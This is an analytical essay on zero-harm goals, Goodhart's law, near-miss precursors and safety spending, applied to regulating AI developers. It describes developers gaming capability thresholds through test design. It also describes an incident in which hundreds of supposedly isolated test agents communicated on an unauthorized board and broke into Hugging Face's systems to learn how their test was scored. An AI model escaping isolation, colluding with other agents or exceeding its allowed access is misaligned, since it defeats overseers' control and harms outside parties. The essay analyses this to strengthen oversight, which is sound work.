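Supporters of numerical limits and capability thresholds can't claim that their approach is immune to Goodhart's law. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophe, and five experts estimate a model's risk as follows:

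| Expert | Estimated yearly risk |
|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000 |
| B | 1 in 5,000 |
| C | 1 in 20,000 |
| D | 1 in 50,000 |
| E | 1 in 200,000 |

The average of the five probabilities is about 1 in 3,900, which exceeds the limit, but the median is 1 in 20,000, which is within it. After seeing the answers, a developer could give reasonable arguments for using the median or for excluding expert A as an outlier.

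A developer can affect whether a model reaches a capability threshold by choosing how to test it. Suppose the threshold is solving half of a set of hacking tasks. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving each task per attempt would fall far below the threshold if given one attempt at each, but would solve about 65 percent of the tasks if given ten independent attempts. A developer can also make a model look safer through the choice of baseline, such as by comparing it with an equally dangerous model that a competitor already sells.

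Experts expect this kind of thing. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper published by an Oxford research group, asked 166 specialists in 2024 how far they agreed with a series of statements, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
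| Companies may play down risks to stay within a limit | 1.44 |
| Thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law | 1.20 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The survey doesn't show how often companies cheat, because it is easy to agree that a conflict of interest "can" influence something. A more telling result is that private-sector respondents were much less supportive than the others of requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, averaging 0.5 against 1.33.

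Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold, although METR had calculated a figure slightly below it. This seems to contradict the fear that targets distort reporting, but the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop, and companies can more easily be honest about a threshold when crossing it does them little harm. A regulator who attaches a severe penalty to a threshold should therefore not leave the measurement to the developer.

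### Making honest reports cheaper

Outside assessors are the most direct remedy, and survey respondents preferred accredited third parties to the companies themselves. But an assessor who depends on a company for income is not independent of it. The health practitioners who were pressured to undertreat injuries were also outsiders to some extent. A regulator could assign assessors and pay them from a levy on all developers, so that no company could replace an assessor for finding too many problems. The regulator could also set the tests, the number of attempts and the method of averaging before anyone saw the results.

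Assessors visit occasionally, while staff are there every day. An AI version of NASA's program could take confidential reports from engineers, remove identifying details and warn other developers. Protecting the companies is more controversial, because people harmed by an AI system should be able to sue. Aviation has a compromise in which American courts can't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a suit for damages, but victims can still sue using other evidence.

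Employers can also reward reporting instead of low injury counts. According to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace regulator, recommends incentives for identifying hazards or helping to investigate near misses, such as T-shirts for safety committee members and modest rewards for good suggestions. There is little evidence that this works. GAO found only one study that tested whether such rewards affect reporting, and it showed no effect. Workers can also game the rewards by filing trivial reports to meet a quota. Some companies in the construction alliance have staff record whether dangerous work has proper safeguards but don't turn the results into a score, because they expect that a score would become a target.

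A regulator could use the Swedish researchers' method to check whether any of this was working. Suppose a developer reports 20 break-ins by its agents in a year, the owners of the affected systems independently report 15, and five appear on both lists. The developer has reported a third of the cases the owners knew about, which suggests that its 20 reports are a third of a true total of about 60. The regulator could then press the developer about the roughly 40 unreported break-ins instead of penalizing it for those it reported. This wouldn't work for incidents confined to the developer's own computers unless employees could safely supply a second list.

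## Do few small accidents mean a low risk of catastrophe?

If a company reports every injury honestly and the number keeps falling, its managers will want to conclude that the chance of a disaster is falling too. Zero-harm programs that count every minor injury depend on this inference. An AI developer makes a similar inference if it argues that its models must be safe because they have done little harm so far.

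### Heinrich's triangle

The inference goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. He concluded from about 50,000 incidents that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none, and he drew the three groups as a triangle. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel (2015) dates the first version of the triangle to 1929. A later version, based on 1,753,498 accidents in 21 industries, had 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for each major injury. Its creators thought it foolish to put all the effort into the few serious injuries when there were also 630 cases of property damage and near misses to learn from.

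Heinrich's followers claim that small accidents outnumber large ones in a regular ratio, and that small and large accidents have similar causes. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) treats these as separate claims.

Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his data no longer exist. But Jörgensen (2015) finds something like a triangle in most countries' accident statistics. This is not surprising, since most people who trip don't break anything. The triangle would appear even if deaths and cuts were unrelated.

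A fall in minor injuries gives a manager reason to expect fewer deaths only if the two have the same causes. Heinrich was writing about similar accidents. If 330 people slip on the same wet stairs, one may well break a hip, and drying the stairs protects all of them. But suppose a factory's minor injuries come from knives and its one death came from a gas leak. Gloves would reduce the minor injuries without making another gas leak less likely.

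### What an injury rate can predict

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues made the best-known recent case against this inference in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2021). Using 15 years of monthly figures from ten construction companies, they found no discernible association between the recordable injury rate and deaths. They also found that the rate was 96 to 98 percent random, meaning that their best model predicted the observed rate in only 2 to 4 percent of trials. A company needed at least 100 months of its own data before its past rate was much use for predicting its future rate.

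"Random" here means that the counts are so small that chance outweighs any real difference between one month and the next, even though the injuries had causes. Hallowell and colleagues give the example of a company with one recordable injury in 200,000 hours. Its reported rate is 1.00, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66. Two injuries in the next 200,000 hours would double the reported rate but would be no evidence that anything had changed.

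Larger companies have the same problem to a lesser degree. In another of their examples, one contractor has seven injuries in 980,000 hours and a second has 24 in 6 million. The reported rates are 1.4 and 0.8, so many clients would hire the second contractor, but the difference could easily be luck. A company would need about 300 million hours of work to report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place.

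The study probably covered 3.26 billion hours of work. Hallowell and colleagues give the total as 3.26 trillion, but that would take about 109 million full-time workers for 15 years, more than ten times as many people as work in American construction. At the American industry's usual death rate of roughly 10 per 100,000 workers per year, 3.26 billion hours implies only about 160 deaths, so the study could have missed a moderate association between injury rates and deaths. It is good evidence that a client or a board can't use the injury rate to judge the risk of death, but weaker evidence that the two are unrelated.

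Yorio and Moore had data on more deaths, and their results were more favorable to Heinrich. They studied 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and checked whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a given year. The table gives their results after adjusting for mine size and the other kinds of incident.

| One more of these in a year | Change in the odds of a fatal accident the next year |
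|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | +37% |
| Injury that led to lost or restricted days | +1%, could be chance |
| Other reportable injury | +1%, could be chance |
| Reportable event in which nobody was hurt | +2% |

The result depends heavily on adjusting for mine size. Without that adjustment, one more disabling injury was associated with odds 6.6 times as high, largely because bigger mines have more accidents of every kind.

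American mines must report certain dangerous events even if nobody is hurt. These include roof falls, explosions of gas or dust, floods, fires that burn for more than 30 minutes and failures of hoisting equipment. All of them could have killed someone, so it makes sense that they predict deaths when ordinary injuries don't. Twenty more of these events in a year would raise the odds of a death by about half. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Neither found that ordinary recordable injuries predict deaths, and the mining study found that severe injuries and dangerous failures do.

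Neither study is about catastrophes, though. Yorio and Moore recorded only whether a mine had a fatal accident in a given year, so an explosion that killed 29 miners counted the same as a truck accident that killed one.

### When deaths and injuries move in opposite directions

Some critics argue that fewer small accidents can even be a bad sign. They cite *Accidents and Fatal Accidents* (Saloniemi and Oksanen, 1998), a study of Finland from 1977 to 1991. In construction, there was a statistically significant tendency for the fatal accident rate to be higher when the non-fatal rate was lower. The death rate also rose when builders had less work under way. Saloniemi and Oksanen thought that fatal and non-fatal accidents probably had different causes.

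Different causes can't be the whole explanation. If deaths and injuries were unrelated, we wouldn't expect one to rise as the other fell. Mendeloff and Gray (2020) make this point in *Measuring Workplace Risks across States* about a similar pattern in the United States. Across 24 states, the correlation between the rates of fatal and non-fatal construction accidents was −0.37. Employers in Georgia reported half as many serious injuries per worker as those in Wisconsin, but Georgia's death rate was 2.5 times Wisconsin's.

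Mendeloff and Gray attribute the pattern mainly to reporting. Employers can suppress an injury report much more easily than a death, and employers who do so are often less committed to safety. Compensation rules also affect reporting, with reported injury rates 30 to 40 percent lower in states where injured workers wait seven days for benefits than in states where they wait three. The pattern also persisted among specialty contractors alone, so differences in how much heavy construction states have don't fully explain it.

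Nobody has shown that the same thing happened in Finland, but Saloniemi and Oksanen warned that non-fatal accident statistics depend partly on how people report and classify accidents. They also had only 15 years of figures, and two series that drift over 15 years can easily appear related even if they are not.

Sidney Dekker used the Finnish result in his case against zero goals, alongside Sherratt and Dainty's comparison of British contractors. Neucom objects that the two don't fit together, since the British companies with more major injuries also had more deaths. This is true, but the whole British sample included only four deaths, too few to refute the Finnish study. Critics can conclude from the Finnish study, at most, that the injury count can fall while the death rate rises.

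### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, contractors at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, had a lunch to celebrate a month without an injury that kept anyone off work. They had just returned when vapor from an overfilled tower ignited, killing 15 people in and around nearby trailers and injuring 180. Workers had been restarting the tower, which separated hydrocarbons, and had filled it far too full. A gauge showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate alarm failed to sound. Liquid overflowed and shot out of an old vent stack that had no flare to burn it off.

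The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and found that the refinery's recordable injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history and about a third of the industry average. Three workers died there that year. The board also found that there had been eight earlier serious incidents involving the same vent stack, that the refinery's owners had investigated only three of them, and that the tower had overfilled during most previous restarts.

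BP already had a zero aim, with stated goals of no accidents, no harm to people and no damage to the environment. These goals covered explosions as well as cut fingers, but BP mainly measured progress by its injury rate, which can stay low while the risk of an explosion is high. A panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rate for a sign that its major hazards were under control.

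### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, on April 20, 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion and fire killed 11 people and sank the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by the contractor Transocean. Executives from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury.

While they toured the rig, the crew was trying to interpret a test of whether the cement at the bottom of the well would hold. The crew had released the pressure in the drill pipe, but it kept coming back, which meant that oil and gas were probably getting into the well. They settled on a harmless explanation, took a reading of zero from a second pipe as proof that the well was sealed, and carried on.

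A presidential commission found that Transocean had been warned in December 2009, when one of its rigs in the North Sea narrowly escaped a blowout. That rig's crew had also relied on a successful pressure test and stopped watching the well closely. Transocean prepared a presentation about the lessons, but the commission found no sign that the Deepwater Horizon's crew ever received it. Similarly, a near miss in 1974 had taught United's pilots about the hill in Virginia, but TWA's pilots had not learned of it.

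In spring 2011, Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history", measured by its injury rate and the potential severity of its incidents. Its executives received about two-thirds of the safety part of their bonuses. After a public outcry, they gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

The statement was tasteless, but the arithmetic behind it was probably correct. Transocean had about 18,000 employees, who would work about 36 million hours in a year. Nine of the dead were its employees, and nine deaths in 36 million hours add only 0.05 to the recordable injury rate. A modest drop in sprains and cuts elsewhere in the company would offset that increase.

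These cases show that a company can be good at preventing falls and bad at preventing blowouts, and that its executives may not notice the difference. Measures that prevent common injuries, such as handrails and gloves, do nothing to keep gas in a well. But the cases don't show that a low injury rate is a warning sign. Investigators looked closely at Texas City and the Deepwater Horizon because people died there, and plenty of companies with equally good injury records have never had an explosion.

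### How much a clean record proves

A developer might accept all this but point out that no AI system has caused mass death, which is the harm that matters here. How strongly does that record suggest that the risk of catastrophe is low?

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is p in every year, and that the years are independent. The chance of n years without one is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The larger p is, the luckier people would have to be to get through all n years. A common convention is to reject any value of p under which a record this good would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value that survives is

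p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly probability not rejected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Ten years without a catastrophe can't rule out a risk of 26 percent a year, and supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without one. The 26 percent isn't an estimate of the risk. Most people have other reasons to think the risk is lower, but those reasons don't come from the record.

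Suppose a regulator thinks the yearly risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. A decade without a catastrophe is likely either way, so it should raise the regulator's probability for the lower risk only from 50 percent to about 52 percent.

Some developers might prefer to count conversations because there are so many, but changing the unit lowers the upper bound without improving the evidence. Suppose people have 100 billion conversations with a company's models in a year and none leads to a catastrophe. The upper bound is then 3 in 100 billion per conversation. At that rate, another 100 billion conversations the next year would produce three catastrophes on average.

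Pooling the industry's experience has the same problem. Ten developers with ten clean years each have 100 developer-years between them, which lowers the upper bound to 3 percent a year per developer. The upper bound on the chance that at least one of the ten has a catastrophe is still about 26 percent a year. Developers also train their models in similar ways, so a weakness in one model may well exist in all of them, and the 100 developer-years provide less information than 100 independent trials would.

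Even the 26 percent is too generous to AI, because the calculation assumes that the risk stays the same. AI models got much better at the Cybench hacking tasks within months, and a clean year with the earlier models is evidence only about those models. To see how much this matters, suppose the yearly risk has doubled every year for a decade. The first eight years were then so much safer than the last that getting through them proves very little, and the whole decade counts for about as much as two years at the latest level of risk. The bound for the latest year is

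1 − 0.05<sup>1/2</sup> ≈ 78%

and the following year would be more dangerous again.

Better safeguards could also make the risk fall, in which case the old record would overstate the risk from today's systems. The record can't show whether the risk is rising or falling, so someone has to examine the systems and the safeguards.

### Learning from near misses

Industries that can't wait for a disaster to reveal their risks study precursor events, incidents that did little harm but showed part of the path to a catastrophe. Nuclear regulators learned to do this through a serious accident. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. They realized what was wrong after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so it wasn't seriously damaged. Eighteen months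 later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made the same mistake, and half the core melted.

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a program that calculates how likely each serious malfunction was to end in core damage, given the safeguards that still worked. A malfunction counts as a precursor if that probability was above 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was above 1 in 1,000. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Nobody was hurt, so the damage would not have appeared in an injury log, but the commission's analysts estimated that it had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage.

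Precursors are useful because they are more common than disasters. Imagine 100 plants that run for ten years with no meltdown. By itself, this record leaves open a risk of up to about 3 in 1,000 per plant per year. But suppose that on ten occasions everything failed except the last safeguard, and that tests show this safeguard fails 1 time in 100. The estimated risk is then

(10 × 1/100) / 1,000 = 1/10,000

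per plant per year, which is thirty times lower than the bound. Had there been 500 such occasions, the estimate would have been 1 in 200, and the operators would have had good reason to shut the plants, even though their record was just as clean.

This only works if people treat a precursor as a failure. Before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had burned partway through the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. On one flight the gas had gone only a third of the way through a seal, and NASA's managers took this to mean a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman replied that the designers hadn't expected the seals to burn at all, so any burning was a sign that nobody understood what was happening. He compared relying on the earlier flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

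Oil and chemical companies changed what they count after Texas City. At the safety board's suggestion, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard in 2010 that has companies track leaks of dangerous material and occasions when a safety system had to activate. The standard arranges these events in a triangle like Heinrich's, with the worst leaks at the top. Every event in it is a step toward a fire, an explosion or a toxic release, so there is much better reason than with Heinrich's triangle to expect the worst leaks to become rarer when the events at the bottom do.

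### Checking that the safeguards are there

Companies can also check their safeguards before anything goes wrong. *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) proposes a measure for building sites. An observer lists every hazard with more than 1,500 joules of energy, roughly that of a person falling two meters, because contact with that much energy is most likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The score is the share of these hazards that have a "direct control".

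A direct control must target the particular hazard, work when people install and use it properly, and keep working if somebody makes a mistake. A guardrail can qualify, but training, warning signs and telling people to pay attention can't, because they fail when a worker is distracted. In one example, a crew lifting a shelter over a pipeline faces nine such hazards, including a suspended load and power lines. Five have direct controls, so the score is 5/9, or 56 percent.

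The score's obvious weakness is that it treats all hazards alike. A site that controls eight of nine gets 89 percent even if the ninth is the power line most likely to kill someone. But an observer can collect the score every day, and finding four missing barriers gives the site a list of things to fix, which a rate of one recordable injury in 200,000 hours does not.

The definition carries over quite well to AI. Telling a model that it must stay inside a test environment is like putting up a sign. A test network with no physical connection to the internet is closer to a guardrail, as long as somebody has checked that the connection is missing. Anthropic's four break-ins resulted from a failure to check this.

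Clean records are also much more useful for judging safeguards than for judging the risk of catastrophe, because people can test a safeguard as often as they like. Within weeks, testers could make 3,000 independent attempts to get past a filter. If all of them fail, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of success is about 1 in 1,000 per attempt. But that bound holds only for attacks like the ones they tried, and attackers may think of others. And two filters that each fail 1 time in 1,000 will both fail more often than 1 time in a million if the same trick defeats both, just as one tsunami disabled three reactors at Fukushima.

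### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest precursor event so far for a loss of control over AI. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, and the agents broke into a real company's systems. In its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

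Any safety argument for OpenAI's tests was wrong if it relied on the agents being unable to reach one another or the outside world. Neither an injury count nor the lack of a known disaster in earlier tests could have revealed the error.

Many agents can misbehave at once if they run on the same model and read the same messages. Someone designing safeguards who assumed that each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1 percent chance of misbehaving would expect about 12 to do so, and monitors could deal with those one at a time. Under that assumption, the chance of 700 misbehaving is effectively zero. Because the failures may not be independent, a developer can't count on most of the agents to behave, or use some of them to guard the others without testing whether they would join in.

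The agents also didn't need a hostile goal. Hundreds of them broke into another company just to find out how a test was scored. Researchers had long predicted that capable systems would take drastic steps for mundane reasons, and this incident is much better evidence for that than a thought experiment.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", but nobody can work out from it how likely a catastrophe is. If it had been the only event of its kind in a year, the formula from the construction example would put the true rate between 0.18 and 5.66 a year. In fact, Anthropic's models also broke into real systems that summer, and nobody knows how many similar tests ended without a break-in or how many break-ins went unnoticed.

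The larger gap is in the next step of the calculation, from hundreds of agents breaking into a company to people permanently losing control of AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can estimate the chance that a stuck valve leads to a meltdown because engineers know which pumps and valves remain and how often each one fails. Nobody has an equivalent list for AI. METR's findings are compatible with 1 in 10 such break-ins leading to a catastrophe, and also with 1 in a million. The implied frequency of catastrophes therefore ranges from more than one every two years, using 1 in 10 and the higher break-in rate, to less than one every 5 million years, using 1 in a million and the lower rate.

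The setting also limits what people can infer. OpenAI had asked these agents to attack computer systems, and an agent that books flights or writes reports may be much less likely to break into anything. But developers watch cybersecurity tests more closely than most of their agents' work, so a similar failure elsewhere might continue longer before anyone noticed.

OpenAI can repair the isolation of its test agents without knowing any of these numbers, and other developers can check whether their own test agents have a way to reach one another. But a drop in known break-ins afterward wouldn't prove that the repair worked, because the company might be running fewer tests or its agents might have become harder to catch. To find out whether the barriers are holding, someone would have to attack them deliberately and record how often they fail.

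## Do resources follow the aim?

It takes staff, money and computing power to test a safeguard by attacking it, count its failures and repair it. A company can adopt an aim of zero without providing any of these. Road safety offers the best evidence on how much the spending matters, because many governments have declared the same aim but differed widely in what they built.

### Sweden's barriers

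On an ordinary main road, a driver who drifts across the center line can kill people who did nothing wrong. In 1998 Sweden began to rebuild such roads, starting with a route where many people had died. Engineers fitted three lanes onto the existing road, two in one direction and one in the other, with a barrier between the two directions. The extra lane switches sides every few kilometers so that drivers in both directions can overtake. The design cuts deaths by around 80 percent and costs far less than a motorway, though many people doubted it at first.

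Road authorities also cleared boulders and trees from roadsides and built roundabouts, which tend to have more crashes than traffic lights but at lower speeds. Carmakers added seat belt reminders. Researchers who observed 3,000 Swedish drivers found that 82 percent wore a belt in cars without a reminder and 99 percent in cars with one. All of these measures work whether or not drivers have heard of Vision Zero.

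Swedish road deaths fell from 541 in 1997 to 221 in 2019 (an earlier count gave 223). Other countries had similar falls:

| Country | Road deaths in 1997 | Road deaths in 2019 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 5,604 | 1,755 | 69% |
| Norway | 303 | 108 | 64% |
| Germany | 8,549 | 3,046 | 64% |
| Denmark | 489 | 199 | 59% |
| Sweden | 541 | 221 | 59% |
| Great Britain | 3,599 | 1,752 | 51% |
| United States | 42,013 | 36,355 | 13% |

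Britain is the most useful comparison for Sweden, because it had no national goal of zero in the years compared and started from almost the same rate, a little over 6 road deaths per 100,000 people. By 2019 the rate was about 2.7 in Britain and 2.1 in Sweden. If Sweden's rate had fallen only as fast as Britain's, about 265 people would have died on its roads in 2019 instead of 221. Norway and Denmark are less useful comparisons because they adopted goals like Sweden's around 2000, and Spain and Germany are less useful because they started with much higher death rates and had more easy improvements left to make.

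That difference is worth having, but most of the fall in Sweden probably came from things that Britain also did, such as buying safer cars and enforcing speed limits. Sweden has made little progress since 2019. It has had between about 200 and 230 road deaths in most years, including around 210 in 2024. Its interim target is no more than 133 in 2030. The aim hasn't changed since 1997, so it can't explain both the steep fall and the plateau. A more likely explanation is what Sweden built and enforced in each period.

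### American cities with the same goal

More than 50 American cities have adopted Vision Zero, starting with New York in 2014. New York lowered its default speed limit from 30 to 25 miles per hour, installed speed cameras near schools, and redesigned dangerous streets. In 2017 it announced that it would spend $1.6 billion over five years. Road deaths in the city fell from about 300 in 2013 to just over 200 in 2018, while deaths nationwide rose by about 12 percent. The city's deaths then rose to about 275 in 2021.

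Kacie Dragan and Sherry Glied used insurance claims from 2009 to 2021 by people on Medicaid, the public program for Americans with low incomes, to check whether traffic injuries fell faster in New York City than in surrounding counties that hadn't made these changes. After the reforms, the city had about 78 fewer injuries per 100,000 people per year than expected from the trend in those counties. Medicaid saved about $91 million in five years. The gains reversed during the pandemic. The counties are an imperfect comparison because people there drive more and walk less, but the study is much better evidence than a count of deaths before and after a mayor's announcement.

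Los Angeles adopted Vision Zero in 2015 and promised to end traffic deaths by 2025. Deaths rose from 186 in 2015 to more than 300 in both 2022 and 2023, a much steeper rise than in the country as a whole. The city budgeted about $27 million for the program in 2017–18, or roughly $7 per resident, while New York planned to spend about $38 per resident each year, though the two cities may not have counted the same things. In 2017 Los Angeles removed traffic lanes in the Playa del Rey neighborhood to slow drivers down, but it put them back within months after angry protests. A city audit in 2025 attributed the program's failure partly to weak political support and poor coordination between departments.

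Supporters often cite Hoboken, New Jersey, a city of about 60,000 people where nobody died in traffic for eight years after January 2017. Hoboken lowered speed limits and kept parked cars away from crosswalks so that drivers could see people about to cross. If a city like Hoboken would normally have one death every two years, the chance of eight years without any is about 2 percent. With more than 50 cities to choose from, one could well have a run like this by luck.

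These are only three cities, and they differ in many ways besides money. Still, New York and Los Angeles had the same goal, but only New York spent heavily and kept most of its changes when drivers complained.

### Paying too much for the last bit of risk

A government can also fail in the opposite way, by spending so much on getting one risk to zero that it neglects larger ones. Psychologists call the underlying tendency zero-risk bias. People with this bias will pay more to eliminate a small risk than to reduce a bigger one by a larger amount.

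In 1993, Jonathan Baron and colleagues tested whether people would favor eliminating one risk over a larger total reduction in harm. They asked people to rank three plans for cleaning up two hazardous waste sites, one causing eight cases of cancer a year and the other four. Two of the plans would prevent six cases a year. The third would prevent only five, but it would eliminate every case at the second site. Forty-two percent of respondents ranked the third plan above at least one of the others.

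In an earlier experiment, Paul Slovic and colleagues showed that wording alone can change how many people want the same reduction in risk. They described a disease that would strike 20 percent of the population. They offered some people a vaccine that protected half of those who took it, and others a vaccine that fully protected against one of two equally common strains but not the other. Either vaccine would cut a person's risk from 20 percent to 10 percent, but 40 percent of those offered the first wanted it, compared with 57 percent of those offered the second.

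Suppose a regulator can afford one of two measures, which cost the same. One removes a 1 in 10,000 risk entirely, and the other halves a 1 percent risk:

0.01% − 0% = 0.01 percentage points

1% − 0.5% = 0.5 percentage points

The second measure reduces risk fifty times as much, even though the regulator can't announce afterward that it has eliminated anything.

Eliminating a risk is sometimes worth extra money. Once smallpox was gone, countries could stop vaccinating against it, and they have saved far more than the eradication campaign cost. But elimination brings such savings only if the risk stays gone without further effort. A developer whose filter has no failures in this month's tests will still have to test it next month, because attackers keep looking for new tricks.

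An organization can aim for zero without making this mistake. Someone who wants no deaths should spend the next dollar wherever it prevents the most deaths. The mistake becomes likely when an organization gives each department its own zero target, because a department with a small risk will then keep asking for money to eliminate it while another department is struggling with a large one.

### Elvik's objection

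Rune Elvik, the Norwegian researcher who studied road safety targets, argued in 1999 that a government that took Vision Zero literally could increase total deaths. If road safety always comes first, hospitals and other safety programs get less money. Raising taxes to pay for road safety also leaves people poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger.

Here is how that could happen, using invented figures. Suppose one extra person dies somewhere for every $50 million that a government takes from other uses. Road barriers that save a life for $5 million are then well worth buying. But once the cheap measures are in place, saving the next life on the roads might cost $200 million, which would cause four deaths elsewhere.

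Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues reply that the objection applies to a policy nobody has adopted, since supporters of Vision Zero accept temporary compromises with cost. They concede that supporters have seldom explained how the goal relates to a society's other goals, and they think the criticism is useful for that reason.

The reply is right about Sweden, where planners chose cheap measures that saved many lives. But it gives no way to tell when a temporary compromise should last. A planner considering the $200 million measure still has to compare it with what a hospital could do with the money, and aiming for zero doesn't help with that comparison.

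Elvik's argument has much less force against spending to prevent extinction, because so many lives are at stake. If $1 billion reduced the chance of killing 8 billion people by 1 in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average, at $125,000 each. American agencies routinely approve safety rules that cost more than $10 million per life saved. But it is hard to know whether the $1 billion would reduce the risk at all.

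### What AI developers spend on safety

The best current figure on resources for safety comes from a snapshot of computing use that Anthropic published in September 2026. Safety work used about 6 percent of the company's computing power for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated on slowing down.

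A share of computing power is easier to check than most claims about safety. Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). But one week may not be typical, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety work. The company also points out that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026). A researcher who spends a month thinking about how a model might deceive its overseers uses almost no computing power. So safety work could use 6 percent of the computing power but occupy a much larger share of the staff.

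Even a small share can be a lot of money. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that serves customers. If half went to research and development, 6 percent of that half would be about $300 million in three months. But if the share stays at 6 percent, spending on more capable models grows at the same rate as spending on safety, and the dollar gap between them widens every year.

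Human reviewers' time may be scarcer than computing power. In August Anthropic's systems checked more than a billion decisions by its own AI agents before the agents acted on them, and blocked about 0.002 percent. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. The Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that about 50 of these, or 1 in 2,000, reach a human reviewer. That may be enough if the automated ranking puts the worst cases at the top, but otherwise people will rarely see those cases.

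In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) built a model to find out where extra computing power for safety research should come from. A developer in the model divides its computing power among safety research, research on more capable AI, and customers. Taking power from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait longer for better models.

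In Gan's model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the danger was lower to begin with. Cutting capability research as well lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. The starting probabilities and the rate at which computing power produces useful knowledge about safety are both assumptions. If researchers are short of ideas rather than chips, the benefit would be much smaller. The model is more useful for showing that a developer can't move computing power to safety without taking it from its customers or its capability research.

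### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety spending, which is no longer in effect. It announced a team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured up to then. The goal was to solve the core technical problems within four years.

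Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to providing the 20 percent.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of what OpenAI had in 2023, not a fifth of whatever it would have later. Suppose the company set aside that amount in each of four years while its total computing power tripled every year, which is about how fast Josh You finds OpenAI's spending on it has grown. Counting the 2023 total as 1, the team's share over the four years would be

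(4 × 0.2) / (1 + 3 + 9 + 27) = 0.8 / 40 = 2%

Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise until employees left and talked about it. A company would find it much harder to drop such a promise quietly if it reported audited quarterly figures for the share of its resources that went to safety.

### Harms that are easy to eliminate

A total for safety spending doesn't show which harms the money goes to. Zero-risk bias would lead developers to spend on harms they can count and visibly eliminate. A team that works on forbidden requests can show that its filter now lets through 1 in 1,000, down from 1 in 20. A team that tries to find out whether a model has goals of its own may have no number to show after a year of work. If managers reward progress they can see, the first team will grow faster, whichever problem is more dangerous.

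There is little evidence that this happens. Anthropic's most impressive results so far are its filters for biological and chemical weapons, which are easy to test, while it describes its findings about misaligned models in phrases such as "very unlikely". But help with biological weapons is one of the most serious dangers, so the company wasn't spending its money on a trivial risk. A problem can also look neglected simply because it is hard, and doubling the staff who study misalignment wouldn't necessarily produce a measurement that nobody knows how to make.

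Anthropic's latest decisions suggest the opposite. In recent months it had moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment and security. It is now moving more than 100 others to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Some of that work will never produce a number that a company could advertise.

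### Anthropic's six weeks

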